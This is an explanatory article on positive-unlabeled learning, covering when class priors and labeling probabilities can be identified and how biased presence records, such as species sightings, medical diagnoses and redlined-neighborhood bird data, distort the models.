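Selecting negatives has an advantage when the modeler is unsure how the data were collected. Wang and colleagues note that these methods depend less on whether the data come from one sample or two, whereas the risk estimators use weights derived for a particular setting. But Elkan and Noto cite a 2003 comparison in which selecting negatives did worse than treating the whole pool as negative with a reduced penalty for mistakes.

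### A rare class or a rarely recorded one

Dividing the scores requires knowing c, and estimating the risk requires knowing π. In the one-sample setting, you can calculate either one from the other, because cπ is the share of cases with a label. On the map, that share is 550/4,000, or 0.1375. But as with the clinic's diabetes records, many pairs of c and π fit the data.

| Label frequency c | Chance of presence, wetland | Chance of presence, dry land | Class prior π | Occupied cells |
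|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 2,500 |
| 0.275 (true) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.055 | 13.75% | 550 |

Every row gives 440 expected records in wetland and 110 on dry land. The species could be common and seldom recorded, or rare and recorded wherever it lives. With more data of the same kind, we could estimate the scores 0.22 and 0.055 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is correct, so π is not identifiable.

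The data still limit π to between 13.75% and 62.5%. The lower limit holds because the species lives in every cell where someone has recorded it. Above the upper limit, c would be below 0.22 and the chance of presence in wetland would exceed 1. In the two-sample setting, the upper limit is the same because the wetland density ratio of 1.6 multiplied by π cannot exceed 1. But the lower limit is close to zero, because the number of records depends on how many the modeler collected.

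Elkan and Noto nevertheless proposed three ways to estimate c from a trained classifier and a held-out set of cases. The first is the average score of the confirmed positives in that set. The second divides the sum of those positives' scores by the sum of all the scores, and is almost equivalent to the first. The third is the highest score in the set. They recommended the average because it is less noisy than a single extreme value.

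On the map, the average score of the confirmed positives is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.055 = 0.187. Dividing the wetland score by this average would give a probability of 1.18, which is impossible. Using the highest score, 0.22, as c gives probabilities of 1.0 for wetland and 0.25 for dry land, and a prevalence of 62.5%. These values are possible, but all are too high.

The explanation is that Elkan and Noto's proof sets P(y = 1 | x) to 1 for a confirmed positive with features x. That case is certainly positive, but P(y = 1 | x) describes all cases with those features, some of which may be negative. For example, a wetland cell with a sighting is occupied, but 20% of wetland cells are empty. Kiryo and colleagues point out that this step implies positives and negatives never share the same features.

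Ward and colleagues proved that two separate samples cannot determine π. The one-sample setting does not avoid this problem, because counting the share of labeled cases gives only the product cπ. Elkan and Noto knew of the proof but thought that being able to count this share solved the problem. Their estimates of c for the proteins were accurate because the two classes hardly overlapped.

### Assumptions that determine the class prior

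A further assumption about the two classes can make π identifiable. The strongest in common use is that the classes are separable, meaning that P(y = 1 | x) is always 0 or 1. Every positive then has a score of exactly c and every negative has a score of 0, so the average score of the confirmed positives is a correct estimate of c.

However, one purely positive region is enough, meaning a combination of feature values that only positives have, even if the classes overlap elsewhere. A doctor might know of a test result that occurs only in people with a certain disease, though most patients with the disease don't have that result. Among people with the result, the share with a recorded diagnosis is c. No group can have a higher share, so an algorithm can search for the group with the highest one, for example by repeatedly splitting the data by one feature at a time, as a decision tree does.

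A slightly weaker assumption is that there is a positive function, meaning a function of the features that is zero for every negative and above zero for some positives. The purely positive region can then have any shape that such a function can define. It might depend on hundreds of measurements together, none of which is conclusive on its own.

Irreducibility is weaker still. It says that the negatives are not a mixture that contains the positive distribution. In other words, one cannot write

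p(x | y = 0) = γ · p(x | y = 1) + (1 − γ) · q(x)

for any share γ above zero and any distribution q. This allows P(y = 1 | x) to come as close to 1 as one likes without ever reaching it. The weaker condition has a practical cost, because without a stronger assumption no amount of data guarantees that an estimate is close to the truth.

The example map violates even irreducibility. Of the 2,000 occupied cells, 80% are wetland and 20% are dry. Of the 2,000 empty cells, 400 are wetland and 1,600 are dry, so 500 of them (400 wetland and 100 dry) can be chosen to have the same mix of features as the occupied cells. These 500 cells are a quarter of the negatives, so γ is 0.25. A method that assumes irreducibility counts them as positives, which raises the estimated number of positives from 2,000 to 2,500 and the estimated prevalence from 50% to 62.5%. This is why taking the highest score as c gave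 62.5%.

The modeler cannot use the training data to check any of these assumptions, because every row of the table fits the data equally well. But if the scores are accurate, the highest score is never above c, so using it as c gives an upper limit on π. With real data the highest score is noisy and may exceed c by chance, so practical methods average over a group of high-scoring cases.

Outside information can replace the assumption. Surveyors could estimate π directly by thoroughly searching a random sample of cells. It would also be enough to know reliably what share of one kind of cell the species occupies. If a ranger knew that the species lived in 80% of wetland cells, c would be 0.22/0.80 = 0.275.

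### Can sightings give a probability of presence?

Ecologists have argued about the same problem for years, in terms of curves instead of regions. In 2006 Lele and Keim proposed a method that seemed to need no outside information. The modeler chooses a formula ψ(x; β) for the probability of presence, such as a logistic curve, and picks the parameters β that maximize

Σ ln[ψ(xᵢ; β) / ψ̄(β)].

The sum runs over the sightings, and ψ̄, the average of ψ over the background points, stands in for the prevalence.

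Royle, Chandler and colleagues also argued that the probability of presence is identifiable, in *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (2012). Their method requires that the sightings be a random sample and that the chance of detecting the species be the same everywhere, which is a version of SCAR. They criticized Maxent for producing poorly defined indices instead of probabilities. They showed that its values were far below the probabilities from a logistic regression on the full data from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which includes absences.

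Hastie and Fithian replied in 2013 that the answer came from the assumed curve. Halving ψ everywhere also halves ψ̄, so Lele and Keim's formula gives the same value for both versions. The two versions can be told apart only if the assumed family of curves excludes one. The logistic family does, because half of a logistic curve is not a logistic curve.

A logistic curve rises almost exponentially where probabilities are low and levels off as it approaches 1. The method uses this leveling off to estimate how close the probabilities are to 1. But if a competitor keeps a species out of half of even the best sites, the species' probability of presence levels off at 0.5, and the method estimates it as 1.

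Hastie and Fithian's example used one logistic curve and another exactly half as high. In *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (2022), Wang, Samarasekara and Stone repeated it with two simulated species whose highest probabilities of presence were about 0.8 and 0.4. Given 5,000 sightings, Lele and Keim's method produced nearly the same curve for both species. That curve was close to the true curve for the first species, so the estimates for the second were about twice the true values.

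In 2015 Solymos and Lele defended the method, arguing that it was valid if the logarithm of the true probability was not a straight-line function of the features and at least one feature was continuous. They thought most realistic models would meet both conditions. The example map fails the second because its cells are either wetland or dry.

Wang, Samarasekara and Stone tested this claim with curves taken from Solymos and Lele's own paper, running 1,000 simulations for each. When the true probability came close to 1 somewhere, Lele and Keim's method worked well with 5,000 sightings but was unstable with 250. When it peaked between 0.75 and 0.83, the estimates varied widely between simulations, even though the conditions held and the fitted formula was correct. For one of these curves, the software failed to find a solution in 31.4% of the runs, compared with 2.2% for a similar curve that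 came close to 1. Increasing the sample to 50,000 sightings helped a lot with the simplest curve but only slightly with the others.

Hastie and Fithian's example shows that if the assumed formula is wrong, the method can give a wrong answer however much data it has. These simulations show that even when the formula is right and the answer is correct in principle, it depends on a bend in the curve that is too slight to measure with a sample of ordinary size.

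Wang, Samarasekara and Stone propose using knowledge of particular places instead. They train a neural network to separate sightings from background points, take the 10% of locations with the highest scores, and assume that the probability of presence there is known. This determines the prevalence, which they use as a constraint when fitting the curve. The known probability can be 1, as in a purely positive region, or a lower figure from an expert or a pilot study.

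Their method gave much more stable estimates than Lele and Keim's for the curves that peaked below 1. They acknowledge that part of this advantage came from giving only their own method the true peak value. When the assumed peak was off by 10%, the estimates were off by about as much. When they assumed a peak of 1 for a species that never reached it, the estimated probabilities were too high everywhere, but the ranking was still correct.

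They defend assuming a peak of 1 by pointing to forests and coral reefs where some species persist for very long periods, and they suggest enlarging the study area until it includes such places. But whether a species is certain to be present anywhere depends on cell size, so Fithian and Hastie's point about stated areas applies here too. It also applies to assuming a particular curve. Under a Poisson model, if the probability of presence follows a logistic curve for one-kilometer squares, it cannot also follow one for two-kilometer squares.

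These methods are still in use despite the dispute. Royle and colleagues' approach is available as software called maxlike, and *maxlike0.1-12 package* (2025), the listing for an August 2025 version, still describes the output as estimates of the probability of occurrence. The documentation in R-universe's *Package 'maxlike'* warns that all such models need a random sample of the places where a species is present. Most collections of sightings are not random samples, and the documentation says to expect biased probabilities from those that aren't.

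## What if some positives are more likely to be confirmed than others?

If the labeling probability e(x) varies from case to case, the confirmed positives are a biased sample of all positives, and dividing every score by the same number c cannot correct the bias. Each score is the product of e(x) and P(y = 1 | x), and the training data alone don't determine the two factors. Every remedy therefore adds an assumption or some outside information. Several remedies can fit the same records perfectly and still give different estimates of which cases are positive.

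### Two species with the same records

On the example map, swapping the two factors turns the wetland species into a roadside species whose observers favor wetlands, without changing the expected records. For each species, the table shows how many of the 1,000 cells of each kind are occupied and how many are recorded.

| Kind of cell | Wetland species: occupied | Recorded | Roadside species: occupied | Recorded |
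|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside wetland | 800 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Roadside dry | 200 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Remote wetland | 800 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Remote dry | 200 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 2,000 | 550 | 1,100 | 550 |

No classifier can tell the two species apart, but a planner who can protect 2,000 cells needs to know which species it is. The wetlands are the best choice for the wetland species, but the roadside species has 1,000 of its 1,100 occupied cells on the roadside land.

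Many other explanations fit too. In each kind of cell, the chance of presence could be anything from the score up to 1, with e(x) equal to the score divided by that chance, so the species could occupy as few as 550 cells or as many as 4,000. SAR allows all of these possibilities, because in each one the chance that a presence is recorded can depend on the features alone.

Assuming SCAR would narrow the range, but to the wrong values. Suppose a separate survey shows that the wetland species occupies half the region. The label frequency c is then 550/2,000, or 0.275. Dividing the roadside wetland score of 0.40 by 0.275 gives 1.45, which is impossible for a probability, so SCAR must be false.

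Without the survey, the modeler would have no such warning. Using the highest score, 0.40, as c gives probabilities of 1.00, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.025 for the four kinds of cell. These are all valid probabilities, and they imply a total of 1,375 occupied cells. Under SCAR that total would be the upper limit, but the wetland species occupies 2,000 cells.

### Weighting by known labeling probabilities

If the modeler knows e(x), the problem has a direct solution. When observers record one occupied cell in 20, each record stands for 20 occupied cells, of which 19 are still in the unlabeled pool. Bekker and colleagues build this reasoning into the training loss. Each confirmed positive counts as a positive with weight 1/e(x), and the method also adds a negative copy of it with weight 1 − 1/e(x), which is zero or less. Unlabeled cases count as negatives with weight 1. The estimated risk is

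(1/n) Σ { s · [ℓ(f, 1)/e + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ(f, 0)] + (1 − s) · ℓ(f, 0) },

where the sum runs over all n cases and e is each case's labeling probability.

In the remote wetland, 40 records with weight 20 count as 800 positives. Their negative copies have a weight of −19 each, or −760 in total. The 960 unlabeled cells also count as negatives, which brings the negative total to 200. The classifier therefore learns the true chance of presence, 800/1,000 = 0.80.

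The same cancellation makes the estimate unbiased in general. A true positive is labeled with probability e, so its average weight as a positive is e · (1/e) = 1, and its average weight as a negative is e · (1 − 1/e) + (1 − e) = 0. True negatives are never labeled and always count once as negatives. The negative copies distinguish this method from ordinary inverse-probability weighting, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection, whereas true negatives have none here.

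Weighting makes the estimates noisier where records are scarce. The remote dry land has about 10 records, and chance typically changes that number by about 3. With a weight of 20, this becomes an error of about 60 in the estimated number of occupied cells, which is really 200. The roadside dry land also has 200 occupied cells, but its typical error is 14. If observers never visited some kind of cell, no weight could make up for the missing records. Kumagai and colleagues therefore assume that e(x) is above zero for essentially every positive.

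Errors in e(x) matter only for the positives, because the negatives carry no labels to weight. Writing ê for the estimated labeling probability, Bekker and colleagues show that the error in the estimated risk is the average over all cases of

y · (1 − e/ê) · [ℓ(f, 1) − ℓ(f, 0)].

Underestimating e(x) does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. The middle term is 0.5 if ê is twice the true value and −1 if ê is half of it. A modeler who thought observers recorded 2.5% of remote occupied cells, when they actually recorded 5%, would give each record a weight of 40 and estimate 1,600 occupied cells among 1,000 remote wetland cells.

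An organization may know e(x) if it designed the recording process, for example by testing a fixed share of patients in each age group. Most confirmed positives come from less orderly processes. Ecologists often correct for uneven observation by how they choose background points, without estimating e(x) for each place.

### Features that affect the recording

When e(x) is unknown, Bekker and colleagues assume that it depends on only some of the features, which they call propensity attributes. This is realistic if the people doing the recording could not see or interpret the other features. For instance, a doctor deciding whether to test a patient can't use a measurement taken a year later.

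The modeler can then divide the data into groups, or strata, whose members share propensity attributes. Within each stratum, every positive has the same chance of a label, so SCAR holds and the methods for estimating c apply. But those methods still need an assumption about the classes, such as a purely positive region, and that assumption now has to hold in every stratum.

Suppose the modeler knows that only roads affect whether a presence is recorded. The highest score is 0.40 beside roads and 0.04 away from them. Using these as the two labeling probabilities gives an estimated chance of presence of 1.00 in all wetland and 0.25 on all dry land. The estimated total of 2,500 occupied cells is too high because no kind of cell is always occupied, but the ranking is correct.

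If the modeler instead assumes that only habitat affects recording, the highest scores are 0.40 in wetland and 0.10 on dry land. The same method then gives a chance of presence of 1.00 beside roads and 0.10 away from them. These estimates fit the records just as well but rank the cells wrongly. Because the estimates of where the species lives depend on the propensity attributes, the modeler has to choose those attributes from knowledge of how people made the records.

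Strata also become impractical with many propensity attributes. Ten yes/no attributes produce 1,024 strata, most of them with little data, and a continuous attribute such as distance to a road has no natural strata at all. Bekker and colleagues therefore fit one model for P(y = 1 | x) and another for e(x) at the same time, using expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current models to estimate the chance that each unlabeled case is positive:

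P(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = f(1 − e) / (1 − fe),

where f is the current estimate of P(y = 1 | x). For an unrecorded cell in the remote wetland, the true values give 0.76/0.96, or 0.79. The second step refits both models, counting each unlabeled case partly as a positive and partly as a negative. The model of e(x) learns only from the share that counts as positive.

Because both models are smooth functions of the features, information from strata that have plenty can be used in strata that have little. Bekker and Davis argue that not every stratum therefore needs a purely positive region.

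Bekker and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, including medical records, news posts and forest types. They added four artificial yes/no attributes to each dataset and used two or four of them to set each positive's probability of being labeled, between 0.2 and 0.8. The joint method ranked cases significantly better than two methods that assumed SCAR, and better than treating the whole pool as negative. The SCAR methods sometimes did worse than treating the pool as negative. They are designed to mark the right number of cases as positive, and if they mark the wrong ones, they add false alarms without finding the missing positives.

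On seven of the eight datasets, the mean squared error of the estimated labeling probabilities was below 0.1. A constant guess of 0.5 would also have met that threshold, with an error of at most 0.09, but many of the method's errors were close to zero. The method had the advantage of being given the attributes that affected the labeling, which modelers often don't know.

### When obvious positives are easier to confirm

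Some methods link the chance of a label to how clearly positive a case is. A doctor is more likely to diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms than one who could easily be healthy. He and colleagues formalized this idea in 2018 with the probabilistic gap,

P(y = 1 | x) − P(y = 0 | x),

which runs from −1 for a sure negative to 1 for a sure positive. They assumed that e(x) rises with the gap, so that positives resembling negatives are less likely to have a label.

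Under this assumption, both factors of the score rise together, so a classifier trained on the labels ranks the cases correctly. Kato and colleagues (2019) assumed this correct ranking directly. But the assumption fails for both species on the map. The wetland species is more likely to be in remote wetland than on roadside dry land, but observers are less likely to record it there. The opposite is true for the roadside species.

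A correct ranking does not determine the probabilities. *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) proposed two sets of assumptions, each of which does determine them. The first requires that positives and negatives never have the same features. P(y = 1 | x) is then 1 wherever there is a confirmed positive, so the score there equals e(x). The second requires that e(x) = k · P(y = 1 | x) for some constant k, and that some cases are certainly positive. The score then equals k · P(y = 1 | x)², and the highest score equals k.

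The table shows what each assumption implies about the records on the map. The second row uses the highest score as c, and the rows for roads and habitat use the highest score in each stratum.

| Assumption | Roadside wetland | Roadside dry | Remote wetland | Remote dry | Occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values for the wetland species | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| SCAR | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1,375 |
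| Only roads affect recording | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Only habitat affects recording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2,200 |
| e(x) proportional to P(y = 1 \| x) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1,974 |
| Classes never overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4,000 |

Every row fits the 550 records exactly. The proportional version comes closest to the true total, but only by coincidence. It puts 1,500 occupied cells beside roads, when there are really 1,000. A modeler who checked only the total against a survey would accept it.

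### Two logistic curves

Another approach assumes a formula for each factor. In Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, both factors are logistic curves with their own coefficients:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(β₀ + β · x) and e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ · x), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

This allows recording to follow a different pattern from the truth, so it doesn't need the probabilistic gap assumption. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that the product of the two curves determines both sets of coefficients, except for which set belongs to which factor. One can see why by taking the reciprocal of the score:

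1/P(s = 1 | x) = (1 + exp(−β₀ − β · x)) · (1 + exp(−γ₀ − γ · x)).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives a sum of exponentials. If the features can take any value, only one combination of exponentials produces a given curve. We can therefore recover the two factors from the data, but we can't tell which one describes whether an example is positive and which describes whether a positive gets confirmed, because a · b = b · a.

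As with Lele and Keim's method for the probability of presence, the answer comes from the assumed shape of the curves, and the result does not apply if either factor has a different shape. The proof also requires more varied features than the map has. The map's two yes/no features produce only four scores, which are too few to determine six coefficients.

To choose between the two orders, Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that the true class has the larger coefficients. They add up the absolute values of the coefficients in each factor and take the factor with the larger sum as P(y = 1 | x). *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) applies the same rule after fitting and swaps the factors if the sums are in the wrong order.

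The two candidates here are the wetland species and the roadside species. On the log-odds scale, the factor that rises from 0.20 on dry land to 0.80 on wetland has a slope of 2.77, and the factor that rises from 0.05 on remote land to 0.50 on roadside land has a slope of 2.94. The rule therefore selects the road factor as the truth. If the records came from the wetland species, this choice would misrepresent the observers' habits as the species' habitat and give 1,100 occupied cells instead of 2,000.

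Furmańczyk and colleagues also include the intercepts in each sum, which makes the choice depend on how the modeler codes the features. If "roadside" is coded as 1 and "remote" as 0, the road factor's sum is 5.89 and the habitat factor's is 4.16, so the rule again selects the road factor. Coding "remote" as 1 instead lowers the road factor's sum to 2.94, and the rule selects the habitat factor. Units have a similar effect, because a slope per kilometer is 1,000 times as large as the same slope per meter. Knowing that roads don't attract the species would be a better reason to prefer one order.

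The method that Furmańczyk and colleagues recommend alternates between two logistic regressions. It starts from a classifier trained on the labels, so the starting point also influences which factor it treats as the truth. They compared it with five other methods on eight real datasets and two simulated ones. When labeling depended on the features and e(x) lay between 0.2 and 0.6, its estimates were closest to the true probabilities, or to those from a model trained on the true classes, on eight of the ten datasets, and its accuracy was highest on five.

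The simulations with logistic labeling were not a hard test of the rule for choosing the order, because the slopes for recording pointed in the same direction as the slopes for the true class and were never larger. Rejchel and colleagues tested their version on 20 datasets with four labeling schemes, and it did at least as well as the earlier methods.

### Comparing groups without knowing the prevalence

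Sometimes the modeler only needs to know how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, show that this ratio, the relative prevalence, can be identifiable even when neither group's prevalence is. Their method, PURPLE (Positive Unlabeled Relative Prevalence Estimator), makes three assumptions:

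- Every recorded diagnosis is correct.
- Within a group g, every patient with the condition has the same chance c_g of a diagnosis.
- Patients with the same symptoms x have the same chance of having the condition, whichever group they belong to.

Together these reduce the product formula to

P(s = 1 | x, g) = c_g · P(y = 1 | x).

Doubling P(y = 1 | x) for all symptoms and halving every c_g would leave the records unchanged, so the data determine P(y = 1 | x) only up to a constant factor. A group's prevalence is the average of P(y = 1 | x) over its patients, so the unknown factor cancels in the ratio of two groups' prevalences.

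Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. A symptom affects 500 patients in A and 200 in B. In both groups, 40% of patients with the symptom have the disease, as do 10% of those without it. Doctors diagnose a fifth of the cases in A and half of those in B.

| | A: with symptom | A: without | B: with symptom | B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| True cases | 200 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
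| Diagnosed | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Group A has 50 recorded diagnoses and B has 80, so the disease looks more common in B. But within each group, patients with the symptom are four times as likely to have a diagnosis as those without it (8% against 2% in A, and 20% against 5% in B). PURPLE learns this 4 : 1 ratio and averages the relative risks over the patients in each group. The ratio of A's average to B's is (4 × 500 + 1 × 500) / (4 × 200 + 1 × 800), or 1.56, which matches the true ratio of 250 cases to 160. The absolute prevalence remains unknown, and in A it could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%.

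PURPLE's estimate depends mostly on the third assumption. If roadside and remote land are the groups on the map and habitat is the symptom, PURPLE would estimate a relative prevalence of 1 for both species, because their records are the same. That is right for the wetland species but wrong for the roadside species, which is ten times as common beside roads.

Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether a less restricted model predicts the diagnoses better, and whether the predicted diagnosis rates match the actual rates in each group. A failed check shows that at least one assumption is wrong. But both species on the map would pass, and Shanmugam and Pierson acknowledge that no check on the records can prove anything about the true class.

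They also consider a plausible violation, in which people in the higher-prevalence group are more likely to have the condition than people in the other group with the same symptoms. For example, a doctor might suspect partner violence more readily when a woman has a given injury than when a man does. In such cases PURPLE underestimates the relative prevalence, so they conclude that if PURPLE finds a group disproportionately affected, the group really is.

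That conclusion doesn't always follow. Suppose that in group B, 80% of patients with the symptom and 20% of those without it had the disease, and that doctors diagnosed a quarter of those who had it. The records would be the same as before, and PURPLE would again estimate that the disease was 1.56 times as common in A. Yet B would have 320 cases and A 250. The estimate of B's prevalence relative to A's is indeed too low, but by so much that it puts the higher prevalence in the wrong group.

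In simulations with two groups of 10,000 and 20,000 people, PURPLE recovered the relative prevalence whether or not the classes overlapped, while an expectation-maximization method did well only when they didn't. Shanmugam and Pierson also simulated diseases using real symptoms from about 450,000 hospital visits. Some other methods gave ratios more than four times the true value, while PURPLE stayed accurate across a range of diagnosis rates. These simulations satisfied PURPLE's assumptions, except for one set designed to violate the third.

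They then applied PURPLE to intimate partner violence. Earlier research suggests that hospitals diagnose only about a quarter of true cases. The data covered adult women admitted to a hospital from its emergency department, with 5,544 diagnosis codes as features. Partner violence was about twice as common among women listed as legally unmarried as among other patients. It was also more common among racial minorities, and more common among patients on Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, than among those on Medicare, which mainly insures older people.

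The model passed both checks, and the results agree with earlier research. But some of that research also relied on diagnoses or medical charts, so it may have the same gaps. The assumption of an equal chance of diagnosis within each group is also doubtful, because doctors probably recognize some injuries more easily than others. If so, PURPLE compares how common the recognizable cases are. Shanmugam and Pierson caution that the results may not apply to women who never reach a hospital.

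They also used PURPLE on about 448,000 comments from news websites, counting a comment as confirmed toxic if most annotators rated it toxic. They could partly check the predictions against the individual ratings. Among comments without a toxic label, more annotators had rated as toxic the ones with the highest predicted chance of toxicity, though not a majority.

### Recent methods

Researchers are still looking for weaker assumptions or more convenient sources of information. In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating e(x) for each case and instead use results from robust statistics and a new assumption about labeling, which they show is more general than several common ones. They report better predictions and shorter running times than the leading alternatives. Kumagai and colleagues still count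 the method among those that restrict the form of e(x), and warn that such methods perform much worse when the restriction is false.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the confirmed positives to be unrepresentative to any degree. Their method needs two unlabeled sets, one from the original population and one from the population where the classifier will be used, and assumes that the negatives have the same distribution in both populations.

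*PUe*, a method that builds on Bekker and colleagues' weighting, focuses on errors in the estimated labeling probabilities. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, divide each weight by the sum of all the weights:

ωᵢ = (1/êᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/êⱼ).

If every ê is half its true value, the weights ω stay the same. But the modeler must know π, which determines the total weight of the positives.

PUe estimates e(x) by training a neural network to separate labeled from unlabeled cases, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. But such a network estimates P(s = 1 | x), which is the product of e(x) and P(y = 1 | x). On the map, weighting each record by the inverse of this product would give the 400 records in roadside wetland the same total weight, 1,000, as the 10 records in remote dry land. The weighted records would then be spread evenly over the region and would no longer show the species'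 preference for wetland. The method makes sense when the classes hardly overlap, because P(y = 1 | x) is then close to 1 for every positive.

The reported results are consistent with this. One test used handwritten even digits as positives, with 65% of the labels on a single digit. PUe raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 87.8% to 92.5%. On small photographs, with vehicles as positives, the method's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.3%. On brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, which are much harder to tell apart, it rose from 69.2% to 69.4%. PUe also improved the accuracy of three other methods on all three datasets. When every kind of vehicle was equally likely to be labeled, PUe made almost no difference.

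Kumagai and colleagues (September 2026) get the missing factor from outside the records. They assume that each confirmed positive comes with a confidence, ideally equal to P(y = 1 | x). This could be the share of annotators who called the case positive, or a radiologist's rating of how likely a scan is to show cancer. Dividing P(s = 1 | x) by the confidence gives e(x). A record in remote wetland has a score of 0.04 and a confidence of 0.80, so e(x) is 0.05, which gives the correct weight of 20.

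They use these weights to maximize the AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank the cases. With this objective, the modeler doesn't need to know c or π, because their values only rescale or shift the quantity that training minimizes and don't change which classifier is best. The confidence doesn't have to be an accurate probability either. Kumagai and colleagues prove that any confidence that rises steadily with P(y = 1 | x) leads to the same optimal ranking. A confidence derived from the biased records would not qualify, because it would also reflect e(x).

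In the main experiments, positives made up 5–20% of the data and one in ten of them had a label, so there were 25 to 100 confirmed positives. The method had the best AUC, or one statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all six datasets. The margins were often small. On handwritten digits its average AUC was 0.898, compared with 0.883 for a similar method that assumes SCAR, and on small photographs the two scored 0.864 and 0.862.

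The confidence values in these experiments came from a classifier trained on 10,000 cases with known true classes, twice as many as the method trained on. An organization with that much checked data could train an ordinary classifier on it instead. In two further tests, human annotators provided the confidence values, which is closer to how organizations might use the method. On photographs, the method scored 0.599, compared with 0.600 when every confidence was set to 1. On images of clothing, it scored 0.829, compared with 0.832 for the method that assumes SCAR.

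Experts can also check some of the unlabeled cases. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* describes a sample of about 1.33 million US veterans, of whom 24,625 had a diagnosis code for self-harm. The researchers used a method for labels that are "selected not at random" to estimate how many of the others had harmed themselves. Four experts then reviewed the charts of 97 veterans without a code, one for each percentage point of estimated probability from 1% to 97%. Reviewing charts across this range can show whether higher estimates go with more real cases. But if most veterans had low estimated probabilities, an estimate of the total number of missed cases would depend mainly on the few charts at the bottom of the range.

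## How does the choice of unlabeled pool change what is learned?

A trained classifier ranks cases by the density ratio r(x), which is the density of the positives divided by the density of the pool. Changing the pool can therefore change the ranking even if the positives stay the same. Anyone who filters text against a pool taken from the web faces this choice, but the most thorough tests come from species distribution modelling, where researchers can use surveys with recorded absences to check which pool gave the better map.

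### Sightings follow observers

A random pool shows which conditions exist in a region. Sightings show the conditions in places where the species lives and someone was there to see it, and people are spread very unevenly. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, estimated that sightings captured about 3 in every 1,000 eucalypts near Sydney but only about 3 in 10 million in the rugged country inland, a 10,000-fold difference in e(x).

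Volunteers' insect records are biased toward roads and cities, while academic records are biased toward protected areas and cities, according to *Revealing biases in insect observations*. Professional botanists also collect near roads. *Documenting biodiversity with digital data* compared herbarium specimens with records from iNaturalist, an app for reporting wildlife. The specimens came from sites farther from roads than the app's records in the most remote of three study areas, but closer to roads in the two more urban areas. In each area, the source with the most records was also the most clustered, which suggests that people often add records near earlier ones.

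More sightings therefore don't necessarily fill the gaps. Oliver, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Global and national trends, gaps, and opportunities*, found that enormous growth in records brought little new knowledge for some groups and regions. *SAGE* cites an estimate by Hughes, Orr and Ma, in *Sampling biases shape our view of the natural world*, that fewer than 7% of the world's five-kilometer grid cells have any record.

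A country's wealth and a species' looks also affect which species get recorded. *Investigating the Spatial Biases and Temporal Trends in Insect Pollinator Occurrence Data* reports that GBIF has records for 96.7% of butterfly species but only 45.4% of bee species and 42.9% of hoverfly species. Most of these records come from a few countries, mainly the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden.

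Uneven visits do harm mainly when the visited places have a different mix of conditions from the whole region, as they usually do. Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009), in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, imagine a region whose roads follow ridges and whose towns stand on the most fertile soil. A model that contrasts sightings with random places there will associate the species with ridges and fertile soil because that is where the roads and towns are. Collectors also choose places for their natural conditions. Hot, dry and strongly seasonal parts of Ecuador have few records, and *Impacts of road networks on the geography of floristic collections in China* attributes such gaps to collectors' preference for places with more species.

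Elith (2013) cautions in *Predicting distributions of invasive species* that a model may reflect survey effort more than the species' distribution. Researchers can't detect this from the sightings alone. Hughes and colleagues note that a trend can even reverse once a researcher accounts for effort.

### Redlining and bird records

Old decisions about people can also shape where observers go. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government body, made maps that graded city neighborhoods from A to D by how safe they seemed for real estate investment. The grades took account of residents' race, and lenders used the maps to decide who got a mortgage. The maps showed D areas in red, which gave redlining its name.

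Ellis-Soto, Chapman and Locke, in *Uneven biodiversity sampling across redlined urban areas in the United States*, matched about 10 million bird records to 9,851 of these neighborhoods in 195 cities. The A areas had 1,289 records per square kilometer and the D areas had 570. There were no bird records in 16% of the A neighborhoods and 26% of the D neighborhoods. The difference in record density persisted after they adjusted for vegetation, protected open space and population density. They also estimated that the list of known species was about 65% complete for A areas and 58% complete for D areas.

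If a bird were equally common in both kinds of neighborhood and recorded in proportion to other birds, the A areas would have about 2.3 times as many records of it per square kilometer. These areas also tend to have more trees. Ellis-Soto and colleagues cite a study of 37 cities in which neighborhoods that were mostly white and US-born in the 1930s now average 43% tree cover, compared with 23% in those where mostly racial and ethnic minorities lived. A model trained with random places as the unlabeled pool could therefore predict that the bird prefers trees, when the difference in records comes from birdwatchers' habits. *Discriminatory U.S. housing policies still affect bird sightings 90 years later* (Villanueva, 2023) quotes Ellis-Soto's concern that wrong maps could lead to wrong investments.

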